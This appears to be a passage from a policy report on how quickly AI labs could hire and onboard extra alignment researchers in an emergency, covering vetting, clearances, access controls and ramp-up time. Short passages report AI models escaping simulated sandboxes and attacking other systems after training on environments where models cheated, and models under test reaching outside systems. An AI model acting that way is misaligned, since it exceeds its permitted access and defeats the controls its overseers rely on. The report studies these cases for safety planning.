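| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen, by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one group of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
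| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

One applicant in 17 got an offer. But mentors choose people who will benefit from close guidance, while labs want people who can work with little of it. The acceptance rate also depends on who applies, and it fell partly because more people applied. The four previous cohorts drew between 878 and 1,454 applicants each, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* Mentors' average ratings of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over those four cohorts.

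### What a quick test can tell a lab

The same data suggest that a lab should not replace its interviews with a quick test. In an unsigned analysis of several cohorts, MATS (2026) found that a standard coding test predicted fairly well who got into the programme, but among those admitted, its correlation with mentors' later ratings was about zero. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined everything measurable in the applications, including education, publications and, where available, reviewers' scores. Together these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts.

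These results are less damning than they look, because each cohort in the calculation had only 55 to 67 people and mentors rated only those who got in. If a test removes everyone who can't program, the people left may differ too little in programming ability for the test to predict anything further. MATS itself concludes that applications can identify people unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the best applicants is largely guesswork.

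A lab that wants to choose between good candidates within days would therefore do better to call their former mentors. Mentors tend to give a fellow similar marks for everything, so their ratings amount to one overall impression, but that impression is based on months of work. MATS also has a second assessment of many alumni, made when it decided whether to extend their fellowships. According to *Applying to MATS*, it considers the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of what the fellow produced in the first 12 weeks. Most fellows continue, so this assessment mainly identifies the weakest. With the alumni's permission, MATS could send these records to a lab in an afternoon.

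### Whether past rejections reflect ability

The hiring bar creates a serious problem for the whole idea of a reserve, since many of the trained people still outside the labs either failed to meet it or chose to work elsewhere. To get many more people than usual, a lab has to do at least one of three things:

- **Lower the bar.** The lab gets more people, but they need more supervision than it normally accepts.
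- **Change the tasks.** Someone who couldn't lead a project might still read transcripts against a written checklist or run an existing test on new versions of a model.
- **Persuade people who chose to work elsewhere.** Many of them would meet the usual standard, and some might come for three months in an emergency when they would never take a permanent job. They include the evaluators whom outside organisations can least afford to lose.

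Nobody has published how often labs reject alumni. In MATS's 2024 survey, 54% of the 72 respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. The survey covered all employers, not just labs, and the other 46% could have been rejected at the first interview or never applied.

Defenders of a reserve can reply that a rejection is often weak evidence about ability. A lab with one post and three good finalists rejects two of them. Similarly, in the MATS summer round, mentors ranked 189 applicants they were willing to consider, and a third of them (63) went on the waiting list because they had no place, at least at first.

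Anthropic's hiring record is weak evidence against this reply. If the company had a fixed number of posts for fellows, the share it hired should have fallen steeply as the programme grew from about a dozen people to more than 200. That share went from 40% to somewhere above 35%. Anthropic apparently found posts for the fellows it wanted, which suggests that it passed over the others because their work hadn't convinced it. But its alignment science team was also growing fast, so the number of posts may have grown along with the number of fellows.

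Better evidence would come from the labs' own records. Interviewers could note, for every finalist they reject, whether they would have hired the person if the lab had had another post or supervisor available. This would take almost no effort. A lab could also compare people it narrowly rejected with people it narrowly hired, by having someone judge their work two years later without knowing who had been hired. If the two groups did equally well, the cut-off mostly reflected the number of places. The comparison would be imperfect, since those hired would have had better models and colleagues to work with. Periods of rapid growth offer another check. If a team triples in size and the new people perform as well as earlier ones, there were capable candidates waiting.

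Given what hiring managers told MATS about their budgets, a shortage of posts seems the least likely explanation. A shortage of supervisors fits the evidence much better. If that is the explanation, many people in the reserve could do the work with some guidance, but a lab can approve 40 new posts in a day far more easily than it can find senior staff to guide 40 people.

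## Vetting, security clearance and access to the models

People use "vetting" for three separate processes that take very different amounts of time. A frontier lab normally runs a background check on a new employee, which takes a week or two. The employee then needs permission to use particular systems, including the lab's newest model, and the lab decides how long that takes. The third process, a government security clearance, usually takes more than six months, but most lab work doesn't require one.

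### The background check

A screening company confirms a new employee's identity, degrees and previous jobs, and searches court records for convictions. In the United States this commonly takes between a few days and two weeks, or longer if records must come from several countries. A lab can run the check while the person works out their notice at their current job, so it often adds no delay. For an independent researcher who could start immediately, it may be the slowest step between signing the contract and starting work.

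Such checks can expose a false CV or a criminal record, but they reveal little about a person's loyalties. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recorder in a conference room where executives briefed government officials. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026), he had studied at MIT and interned at Akamai, SAP and Microsoft. An ordinary check would probably have found nothing wrong. His attorney denies any foreign subterfuge, and OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed source code or model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

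Months of mentoring in a fellowship don't replace security vetting, because a mentor has no reason to ask about debts or contacts with a foreign government.

### Permissions inside the lab

Frontier labs publish more about how they control access than about how they vet staff. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it adopted a stricter security standard, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The new measures included requiring two people to authorise certain actions and capping the rate at which data can leave the company's systems. Model weights are very large files, so a cap can make copying them slow enough for someone to notice. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* explains that under two-person authorisation, nobody has permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needs it asks a coworker for time-limited access and gives a business reason.

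OpenAI also has a policy of "information tenting", under which only staff formally admitted to a project may see or discuss it, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. A newcomer who has passed every check might therefore still not know what nearby teams are working on.

Such measures are usually judged against the five security levels defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. According to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, level 1 is enough against amateurs, level 3 against criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made the lab a priority target. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters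 could not verify this. If it is right, the labs are only just reaching the level meant to cover insiders. Anthropic's 2025 standard didn't claim to stop a recruit planted by a government. It excluded state programmes that target the company through "insider compromise", according to a passage quoted in the essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* deals with the techniques and know-how behind a model, which are harder to locate than its weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, giving each person only the part they need. This know-how is hard to protect when a lab uses a reserve, because members might join for three months and then return to a nonprofit, a university or a competitor. They would still remember how the lab trains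 its models after it closed their accounts.

### Which tasks need which access

No lab appears to publish a list of alignment tasks and the access each one needs, so the access levels given below are estimates based on what the work involves.

| Task | What the researcher has to use | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| Design evaluations and write the code for them | Public or open-weight models | A contract |
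| Build model organisms, or study the inside of a model | Open-weight models | A contract |
| Run tests on an unreleased model and read the transcripts | The model, through an interface | Background check and permission for that model |
| Study the inside of an unreleased model | Tools that run on its weights | The same, plus a narrower permission |
| Find out which part of training caused a problem | Training code, data and environments | The same, plus admission to the training project |
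| Test a model on classified subjects | Classified information | All the lab's permissions for that work, plus a clearance |

Outsiders can do much of this work on open-weight models, which anyone can download. For example, they can write a set of tests, debug it on an open-weight model and give it to a lab employee to run on the new model. But work on an open-weight model can't show whether the new model is hiding something.

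An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows the limits of what researchers can do without internal access. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. They then tested it in simulated computer systems, using a second model to simulate everything it connected to. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attack other simulated systems, while several publicly available Claude models did not misbehave to the same degree. A newcomer without special permissions could have built the simulations, but producing the trained model required access to Anthropic's training environments.

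Anthropic was short of people for some of its restricted work. By spring 2026, its teams were producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide on every environment the automated review flagged. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. More trained reviewers might have helped, but they would have needed access to the environments Anthropic uses to train its best models.

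### Why a lab would be warier in an emergency

A sudden advance makes a model a more attractive target for theft, and the rush to study it leaves less time to vet the researchers. A foreign intelligence service that heard a lab was hiring dozens of people within weeks would also have an unusually good chance of getting an agent hired.

Suppose each newcomer has a small, independent probability *p* of secretly working for somebody else. The chance that a group of *n* newcomers includes at least one such person is

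1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 40 newcomers, the probability is about 4% if *p* is one in a thousand and about 18% if *p* is one in two hundred. Nobody knows the true value of *p*, but it is probably higher when a lab checks people in a hurry.

Honest newcomers add some risk too, because an attacker can take over their accounts. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model in July 2026 to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code. Anybody who could open that repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own job. Its complexity may once have deterred some intruders, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work, and its model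 weights, elsewhere under strict controls.

How much this should count against newcomers depends on what a lab lets them access. The two best-known insider cases involve ordinary staff, not emergency hires: the engineer arrested in October, and a former Google employee whom a jury convicted in January of stealing AI secrets on behalf of China. If 4,000 people at a lab can read most of its code and only 100 can access the weights, giving 40 newcomers both kinds of access increases the first group by 1% and the second by 40%. These head counts are invented, but the contrast is realistic. RAND has advised AI companies to reduce the number of people with access to the weights. A lab has a strong reason to keep newcomers away from the weights, but a much weaker one to stop them from testing the model through a monitored interface.

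Access restrictions also take up colleagues' time. If 40 newcomers each made two access requests a day, and a coworker needed five minutes to judge each one, the approvals would take almost seven hours of staff time daily. The coworker has to understand the experiment to judge the request, so the lab can't simply give the job to an administrator.

American law generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin, and a lab that did so would lose a good part of the reserve. Some managers may still be tempted to treat foreign researchers as the main danger. City AM notes rising concern about xenophobia in high-trust jobs at technology companies, where much of the talent is of Asian descent.

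### What labs tightened in 2026

A newcomer would start with fewer permissions now than a year ago. Anthropic says it has cut the number of human and software accounts that can reach its model weights or customer data at any time, and that it now blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It made most of these changes before the July incidents, in which models under test got into outside computer systems. Since then it has extended its monitoring to most internal use of AI agents.

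OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also uses AI models to search those systems for excessive permissions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). In November, the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the responsible approach was to train frontier models with no live internet access, and that it had restructured its research systems to cut off whole clusters. A researcher used to downloading software packages mid-experiment would probably have to work differently.

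Most of these changes are meant to contain models, not to screen staff, and neither company appears to have announced stricter background checks. Anthropic's new rules for outside evaluators could even make it easier to use newcomers. Anthropic asks organisations testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to work in a hardened sandbox, normally with no connection except to the model. They have to verify the set-up before each evaluation and run a monitor that alerts a person if the model goes out of bounds. Since outsiders can already test unreleased models this way, Anthropic could let a new employee do so on the same terms as soon as the background check is complete, and decide about wider access later.

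### How a US security clearance works

Nobody can apply for an American clearance on their own. A sponsor, either a government agency or a company approved for classified work, has to confirm that the person's job requires one. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire. Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* explains that investigators next examine the person's jobs, finances, foreign contacts, travel, criminal conduct and drug use, and may interview employers, neighbours and relatives. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of these investigations. Finally, officials called adjudicators weigh the findings and decide whether to grant the clearance.

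The latest figures for company employees cover April to June 2026 and come from a DCSA presentation reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform of federal vetting, gives times for the government as a whole by level of risk in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The moderate level includes Secret clearances, and the high level includes Top Secret.

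| Measure | Secret or moderate risk | Top Secret or high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Company employees, average of all cases, April–June 2026 | 197 days | 243 days |
| – starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| – investigation | 59 | 97 |
| – adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Whole government, fastest 90% of cases, January–March 2026 | 85 | 148 |
| Whole government, preliminary decision, April–June 2026 | 11 | 24 |

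A lab should plan with the figures for company employees, 197 and 243 days. The government-wide times are much shorter partly because they exclude the slowest tenth of cases. But companies still seem to wait longer when both figures exclude those cases. For October to December 2025, ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gives 156 days for Secret and 227 for Top Secret, compared with 92 and 205 for the whole government.

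None of these numbers is very reliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), from the audit office of the US Congress, found serious reliability problems in clearance data, including a DCSA calculation error that affected its timeliness statistics. Jones notes in *DCSA Processing Times* that the council first gave the Secret figure for late 2025 as 104 days and later changed it to 92 without saying so. Errors of that size wouldn't change the conclusion for a lab. At the recent rate, METR's time horizon doubles twice in eight months, so if a researcher applied for a Top Secret clearance when a model caused alarm, the best models could handle tasks four times as long by the time the clearance came through.

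Automation may shorten the wait. In June 2026, a DCSA official described using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a person (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). But company employees still waited an average of 197 days or more in the same quarter, and adjudication took over half of that time.

The quickest way for an agency to get someone working is to make a preliminary decision after checking the form, fingerprints and the most informative records. The person can then start while the investigation continues. About 80% of workers don't have to wait for the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only half of agencies had supplied data. Permission to start work doesn't necessarily include access to classified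 information. For that, the applicant needs an interim clearance, which the government can withdraw if the investigation turns up a problem.

A president can grant access much faster. In January 2025, Donald Trump authorised interim Top Secret access, for up to six months, for incoming officials whose investigations had not finished. He could presumably do the same for 40 alignment researchers. The risk is that some investigations may never be finished. Homeland Security News Wire cites an MS Now report that one aide worked at the White House for more than a year without completing the normal process.

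### Citizenship

Only American citizens can hold a full US clearance. Under Executive Order 12968 of 1995, an agency may give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access for a particular project. The information must be of a kind that the United States could release to that person's country, and investigators must be able to cover the previous ten years of the person's life. Someone who has studied in three countries may fail the second condition.

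This rule could exclude a large part of the reserve, but no fellowship seems to publish the citizenship of its alumni. The visa worries in MATS's small 2024 survey suggest many fellows were not American. If half of the estimated 30 to 270 available people were citizens, 15 to 135 would be eligible to apply. If one in ten of the whole reserve already had a clearance, a lab could call on 3 to 27 people without waiting for vetting.

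Britain puts more weight on residence. Applicants for Security Check clearance, which allows regular access to secret material, normally need to have lived in the country for about five years. Developed Vetting, for top secret material, normally requires about ten. Some posts are open only to British citizens, and applicants need a sponsor, as they do in the United States. A German researcher who has lived in London for six years might therefore get clearance to work at the UK AI Security Institute but could not get full American clearance.

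A government could also restrict foreign researchers' access to models without classifying anything. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, with an exception for permanent residents. If these rules covered the weights or training methods of frontier models, a lab might need a licence before sharing them with a foreign researcher.

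### When a clearance would matter

Few lab employees need a security clearance today. Ordinary alignment research on unreleased models involves company secrets rather than state secrets. The employees who do need a clearance work on products for the government or on tests that involve classified knowledge, such as how nuclear weapons work. Anthropic built the Claude Gov models and limited access to people who work in classified environments, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic is building new Claude AI models specifically for US national security*. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon to deploy its models in classified settings, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race*.

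Under an executive order of June 2026, companies may voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The testing framework is confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but government oversight has not so far made the models themselves classified.

Under current US rules, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. This normally excludes a lab's own research, so an official's signature would not be enough to classify frontier research in general. The government could bring that research under the rules by contract, by taking control of a project, or through a new law like the Atomic Energy Act, which made information about nuclear weapons secret regardless of who discovered it.

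A threat to encryption might prompt such a step. In December 2026, the National Security Agency described discoveries by leading AI companies as a "significant threat" to encryption, although it and other officials said in a joint statement that the risk was not immediate and widespread. A model that could break widely used codes would give the government a strong reason to restrict who works on it and an alignment team an equally strong reason to want more people.

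Classification would affect the lab's existing staff first. Foreign employees could lose access to the model they were studying, and citizens without a clearance would have to apply alongside the new recruits. The alignment team might shrink while the lab was trying to double it. A temporary exemption for current project staff would avoid some of this, but would be harder to justify for new recruits. A reserve whose members already had clearances would be far more valuable in this scenario than in any other.

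### Two people, two timetables

Suppose an American MATS alumna works for a defence contractor and holds a current Top Secret clearance. A lab can select and sign her in about a week, and run its background check during her two weeks' notice. On her first day, she could test an unreleased model through a monitored interface. Her clearance doesn't entitle her to use the lab's systems, but it means investigators have looked into matters the lab can't easily check.

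If the government had classified the project, her clearance would save months. Within the Department of War, accepting someone who already has the right level of clearance takes up to two days. There is no comparable figure for other agencies. The lab would also need approval to sponsor her. The government continuously checks cleared people against various records, and ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved alert from these checks can stop a move to a new project, with no reliable timetable for resolving it.

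Another hypothetical candidate is an Indian citizen who has lived in London for two years and has just finished a MATS extension there. He has the right to work in Britain but has never been vetted. The lab's London office could also hire him in about a week. Checking his records in two countries might take another two to four weeks, during which he could write evaluations and test them on open-weight models. Once the check was complete, he could run the evaluations on the unreleased model under the same conditions as his American colleague. The lab might not give him access to the weights at any point during the crisis, but that would matter only if he specialised in studying model internals.

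Classification would end most of this, because he could not get a full American clearance and two years in Britain would normally be too short for a British one. He could still use public models to write tests for cleared colleagues to run, but they might not be allowed to tell him the results, which he would need to design the next test.

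## How long a new researcher takes to become useful

A new researcher who has signed a contract, passed the background check and received the right permissions may still need weeks or months to produce anything the lab can rely on. No frontier lab appears to have published how long its alignment hires take. The closest evidence, from research fellowships and studies of new software developers at large companies, suggests that becoming useful takes most outsiders longer than selection and vetting combined.

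### What a trained newcomer still lacks

Suppose a MATS alumna joins a lab to find out whether a new model behaves worse when it seems unsupervised. She knows how to design such a test and what to look for in the transcripts. But she has never used the lab's code for running experiments, and she doesn't know how to book computing time, where colleagues store their results or which tests the team no longer trusts. Even a former Anthropic fellow would have some of these gaps, because fellows mostly work on infrastructure outside the company.

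She also can't look up an unpublished result until she knows it exists. A colleague may have run nearly the same test on an earlier model and found that it raised false alarms. Small organisations have this problem too. In 2024, new MATS fellows were extending a former fellow's research, but at first nobody put them in touch with that person.

Better documentation would help only to a limited extent. *Mining Micro-practices from Operational Data* (Zhou and Mockus, 2014) uses the term "micro-practices" for the small habits people on a software project have for testing code, fixing bugs or guiding newcomers. Teams usually leave these habits undocumented or describe them incorrectly, so new people learn them by doing the work.

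New researchers can also ask colleagues, but it takes a long time to get to know the right people. *Large-Scale Analysis of New Employee Network Dynamics* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) followed 11,083 people who joined Microsoft in early 2022 and matched nearly all of them with longer-serving employees in similar jobs. It counted the colleagues each person met, emailed or messaged each week. The newcomers' networks kept growing, but after six months they were still significantly smaller than those of the longer-serving staff. Remote work probably slowed these newcomers down. A lab that put its recruits in one office might do better, unless its security rules stopped them from discussing their work with anyone outside their project.

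### What fellows produce in their first months

Fellowships show how much a capable person can do on a new research project with good support. After the ten-week main programme, MATS fellows who continued into the 2024 extension generally felt that they had only just built up momentum and were far from having results strong enough to publish. By the end of the four-month extension, about 75% had published a paper, blog post or piece of software, and roughly half had a peer-reviewed paper. These were the more successful fellows, since MATS had accepted only 36 of the 50 who applied to continue.

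A lab in a crisis needs a result good enough to act on, not a peer-reviewed paper, and it can save newcomers the weeks that fellows spend choosing a topic. But fellows get at least an hour a week with a mentor and often work on small codebases of their own, which are easier to learn than a lab's. Fellows also struggled more with research methods and the details of machine learning than with basic programming, and a lab's internal software guides wouldn't help much with the first two. Ten weeks to a first useful result therefore seems a reasonable guess for a former fellow new to the lab, although some would need much less for a simple task.

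### How long new software developers take

Researchers have studied new software developers for much longer than new alignment researchers, and the jobs overlap because both involve writing code inside a large system that other people built. Zhou and Mockus measured how developers become fluent in a project. In three small and medium-sized projects, the number of tasks a developer completed each month levelled off within a few months. In a large project, this took up to twelve months. But after adjusting for task difficulty, they found that productivity was still rising when their measurements ended after three years. They therefore estimated that developers take three years to become fluent at a large project's central tasks.

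So newcomers can be busy long before they are good at the hardest work, as happened at Microsoft. *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, by Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, used code from eight Microsoft product groups up to early 2014 to measure how long new developers took to reach the median output of existing staff. They caught up on the number of code changes in roughly half the time they took to catch up on the number of files changed, which requires a broader understanding of the product. The exact times are confidential, but the paper says it takes "weeks or months" before new hires make a major contribution.

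Rastogi and colleagues also surveyed 411 developers who had been at Microsoft for 6 to 13 months. About two thirds said that poor documentation delayed their first contribution, and people in most groups also blamed the wait for access and permissions. Having a mentor, already knowing the tools and asking questions without waiting for help all shortened ramp-up in most groups. At Google, the three main obstacles were new technology, poor or missing documentation and finding people with the right expertise, according to *Developer Onboarding and Ramp-Up Time*, a newsletter from the developer productivity company DX. Engineers who joined remotely at the start of the pandemic took three to six weeks longer to ramp up.

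At Microsoft, developers with at least a year's experience took about 20% longer than beginners to make their first contribution, possibly because managers gave them harder work. Respondents disagreed about whether it helped to know the team beforehand, for instance from an internship. A lab's reserve of former fellows would probably start faster than strangers, since they know the research questions and some of the people, but the Microsoft survey only weakly supports this.

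A lab also couldn't tell early on which newcomers would do well. At Microsoft, people who made their first contribution quickly did not consistently reach full productivity sooner. Google's researchers found measures of coding speed that tracked how a large group of new hires ramped up, but warned that these measures varied far too much to judge an individual by.

New alignment researchers could take less or more time to become useful than new product developers. A new evaluation is often a fairly separate piece of code, so its author can start with less knowledge of the surrounding system than someone repairing a search engine needs. But the author also has to interpret the results. A programmer often learns within minutes that a change has broken something, while a badly designed test for deception can produce reassuring results that nobody questions for weeks.

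### Brooks's law

While newcomers learn, they take up the time of people who already know the work. Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. When the project fell behind, he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he generalized from the experience to Brooks's law: "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later".

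Experienced staff have to stop their own work to train newcomers, and a larger team needs more coordination. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk to each other. *AI 2027* describes a surge that multiplies the staff by five. If a team grew from ten people to fifty, the number of pairs would rise from 45 to 1,225, about 27 times as many. Most of those pairs would never need to talk if the lab divided the work sensibly, but someone would have to spend time dividing it.

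Researchers have tested the claim about team size more often than the claim about late additions. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) examined 201 projects with more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found that individual productivity fell strongly as teams grew, and that changes in how people worked together could explain the fall. But they counted anyone who had contributed within the last 294 days as part of a team. Big open-source projects attract many volunteers who fix one bug and leave, which lowers average output even if nobody slows anybody else down. A lab's paid, full-time staff would not lower the average in this way.

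Other researchers have found the opposite. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) reports that output grew faster than the number of people in GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors, though this effect weakened once a team had more than ten. Gote and colleagues argue that such disagreements come largely from how researchers select projects and measure productivity. The software used to extract the data can matter too. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (*Oops!... I did it again*, 2025) repeated three influential studies of software projects with four tools, and the choice of tool changed one study's conclusion.

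A simulation comes closer to testing what happens when a manager adds people to a project already under way. *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) modelled a software project and varied how fast people left, how fast the manager hired and how quickly new staff settled in. Together these rates could increase cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60 percent. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that a manager who ignores settling-in time could misjudge a schedule badly.

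Brooks's law should apply more to some kinds of safety work than to others. Forty people can run separate tests on a model without much contact, as long as each has a clear assignment. But the lab needs a single verdict on whether to release the model, so someone has to notice when two results contradict each other, find out why, and combine the evidence. That job gets harder with every test. A lab with a year to decide has time for three slow months at the start. If it has to decide in eight weeks, the same hires could leave it with less evidence than it would have gathered without them.

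### When a new hire repays the time spent on them

*How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law* (2014), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, treats training as an investment. A newcomer takes up some of the team's effort for a while and contributes nothing, then starts to make up for it with their own output. In a slightly more realistic version, the newcomer's output rises gradually from the first day.

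Suppose supervision takes a share *m* of one colleague's time for *M* months. The newcomer's output starts at zero and rises in a straight line for *L* months until it reaches a share *p* of what a colleague produces, where it stays. After *t* months, as long as *t* is no greater than *L*, the newcomer has produced a total of

*pt*² / 2*L*

months of a colleague's work. Once supervision has ended, it has cost *mM* months in total. If break-even falls between *M* and *L*, one can set the two equal and solve for *t*:

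*t* = √(2*mML*/*p*).

For example, if a colleague spends a quarter of their time for three months on someone new to the lab (*m* = 0.25, *M* = 3), and the newcomer takes six months to reach 60% of a colleague's output (*L* = 6, *p* = 0.6), break-even comes after √15 ≈ 3.9 months. If the newcomer instead produced nothing for three months and then worked at 60%, break-even would come after 4.25 months, so the shape of the rise doesn't matter much.

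A former fellow returning to the same team should need less help. Say that a colleague spends a tenth of their time on them for one month, and the fellow reaches 60% after two (*m* = 0.1, *M* = 1, *L* = 2, *p* = 0.6). Break-even now comes while supervision is still going on, so the cost up to that point is *mt* and the formula becomes

*t* = 2*Lm*/*p*,

which is 0.67 months, or about three weeks.

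These inputs are illustrative. The six-month figure is within the range that Zhou and Mockus found for software projects of different sizes, but nobody has measured any of the four quantities for alignment hires. The table shows the total gain or loss for a group of 50, measured in months of an experienced colleague's work.

| Time after starting | 50 people new to the lab | 50 former fellows of the same team |
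|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −10 | +2.5 |
| 2 months | −15 | +25 |
| 3 months | −15 | +55 |
| 4 months | +2.5 | +85 |
| 6 months | +52.5 | +145 |

Three months after hiring 50 strangers, the lab has lost 15 person-months of work, so if it had to make its decision then, it would have been better off without them. By six months, they have more than made up for the loss. The former fellows are a net gain almost from the start, but Anthropic probably has only 10 to 55 such people to call on, and it chose not to offer many of them a job.

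The square root in the first formula makes the result less sensitive to the inputs than one might expect. Doubling *m* or *L*, or halving *p*, raises the break-even time for strangers from 3.9 to 5.5 months. The equivalent of doubling *m* is quite likely in a crisis, because newcomers need guidance from the people who best understand the alarming AI model. The calculation treats an hour of the supervisor's time as equal to an hour of any other colleague's. If the supervisor's time is worth twice as much, that has the same effect as doubling *m*.

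The model also assumes that a newcomer's work never does net harm. A careless test that makes a dangerous AI model look safe could do more harm than no test at all. A lab could reduce that risk by having an experienced colleague check every result, but this again takes more of that colleague's time.

Newcomers become useful much sooner in simpler jobs. Suppose they only compare transcripts with a written checklist. They take up a tenth of a colleague's time for two weeks, and by the end of that period they reach 40% of a colleague's output. After about a week, they have done as much work as the colleague lost by helping them. This helps when a lab has thousands of transcripts, but the lab still needs people to write the checklist and interpret the findings.

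### How many newcomers a team can supervise

In this model, the time to break even doesn't depend on the number of hires, because fifty people produce fifty times as much as one and need fifty times as much supervision. The formula would give the same 3.9 months for 5,000 new researchers, but a lab can only take on as many as its supervisors can handle, and no lab could supervise 5,000.

*N* newcomers need *mN* full-time colleagues' worth of supervision. If a team has *S* people able to supervise, and each can spare a share *s* of their time, then

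*N* ≤ *sS*/*m*.

Twenty supervisors who can each spare a quarter of their time could take on 20 strangers or 50 former fellows at once. Fifty strangers would need the equivalent of 12.5 full-time supervisors for three months. If the lab hired all 50 anyway, each would get less help, take longer to learn and make more mistakes for others to find.

The surge in *AI 2027* shows how tight this limit can be. If each of the forty newcomers took up a quarter of a colleague's time, together they would occupy the entire original team of ten. For three months nobody would be free to investigate the model, yet in the story the enlarged team catches it out within weeks. Using the figures for former fellows, the newcomers would occupy only four of the ten for a month. The story is therefore much more believable if the company already knew the people it brought in, or if its AI systems did most of the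 supervision.

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was growing threefold a year. If it grew steadily at that rate and few people left, about 24% of its members at any moment would have joined in the past three months. If each newcomer took up a quarter of a colleague's time, together they would take up about 8% of everyone else's. Doubling the team within a month would take up 25% of the existing members' time. Tripling over a year is easier because people who arrive in spring can help those who arrive in autumn.

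However, fast growth leaves a team with little experience. When a team triples in a year, two thirds of its members have been there for less than a year. If it triples three years in a row, at most one person in 27 has been there for three years, which is how long developers needed to become fluent at a big project's central tasks. In an emergency, everyone else would need answers from that small group at once.

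Kidd believed that one manager on Anthropic's team had 18 people reporting to them. Meeting each person for an hour a week would fill nearly half of that manager's 40-hour week. If a newcomer needs a quarter of a colleague's time, or ten hours a week, the manager could fully supervise only four newcomers, even with no other duties. On such a flat team, other colleagues have to provide most of the daily help.

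A lab could ask staff who joined in the past year to teach newcomers the code and tools, leaving senior researchers to choose projects and check conclusions. This may work quite well. Microsoft developers told Rastogi and colleagues that the most helpful people for new employees were those who had recently got up to speed themselves. Recent hires still remember what confused them, and their time is usually less scarce than a senior researcher's. Kidd described a similar division at Google, where different people manage the research and the staff, and MATS splits work in roughly this way between mentors and research managers.

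A lab could also hire supervisors, but they are hard to find. MATS uses "amplifiers" for people who make others more productive, such as research managers. Kidd said that organisations with about 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers more than any other kind of hire, but struggled to find good managers who had enough research experience. Even an excellent manager from outside would have to learn the lab's systems before answering questions about them.

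### Whether AI tools shorten ramp-up

AI systems can now answer many questions that newcomers would otherwise ask colleagues. *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (2026) describes a chat assistant built for this purpose, because newcomers learn a codebase largely through mentoring, which takes experienced developers away from their own work. The assistant finds relevant passages in the project's code and bases its answers on them. A lab could build one that also searches the internal reports each person is permitted to read. The paper measures the cost of building the assistant but not how much time it saves.

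Some users of AI coding tools report needing less help from other people. Several of the 11 developers interviewed at the bank BNY Mellon for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) felt more self-sufficient, and one compared the assistant to a co-worker. Most respondents in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) reported benefits in writing and understanding code, but 13 of 57 saw little or no gain. Some of these said the tools could produce standard code but not custom or complex logic.

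In experiments, AI assistants have helped inexperienced people most. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which access to an AI assistant increased completed tasks by 26% on average, and by more for less experienced developers. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that senior developers who knew their codebase well gained little or nothing. It also describes a randomised study in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 19% on their own projects, though they believed they were working faster. Most of this research covers individuals using a single assistant. Today's agents can carry out much longer tasks, so the slowdown for experts may well have disappeared, and newcomers may gain considerably more than 26%.

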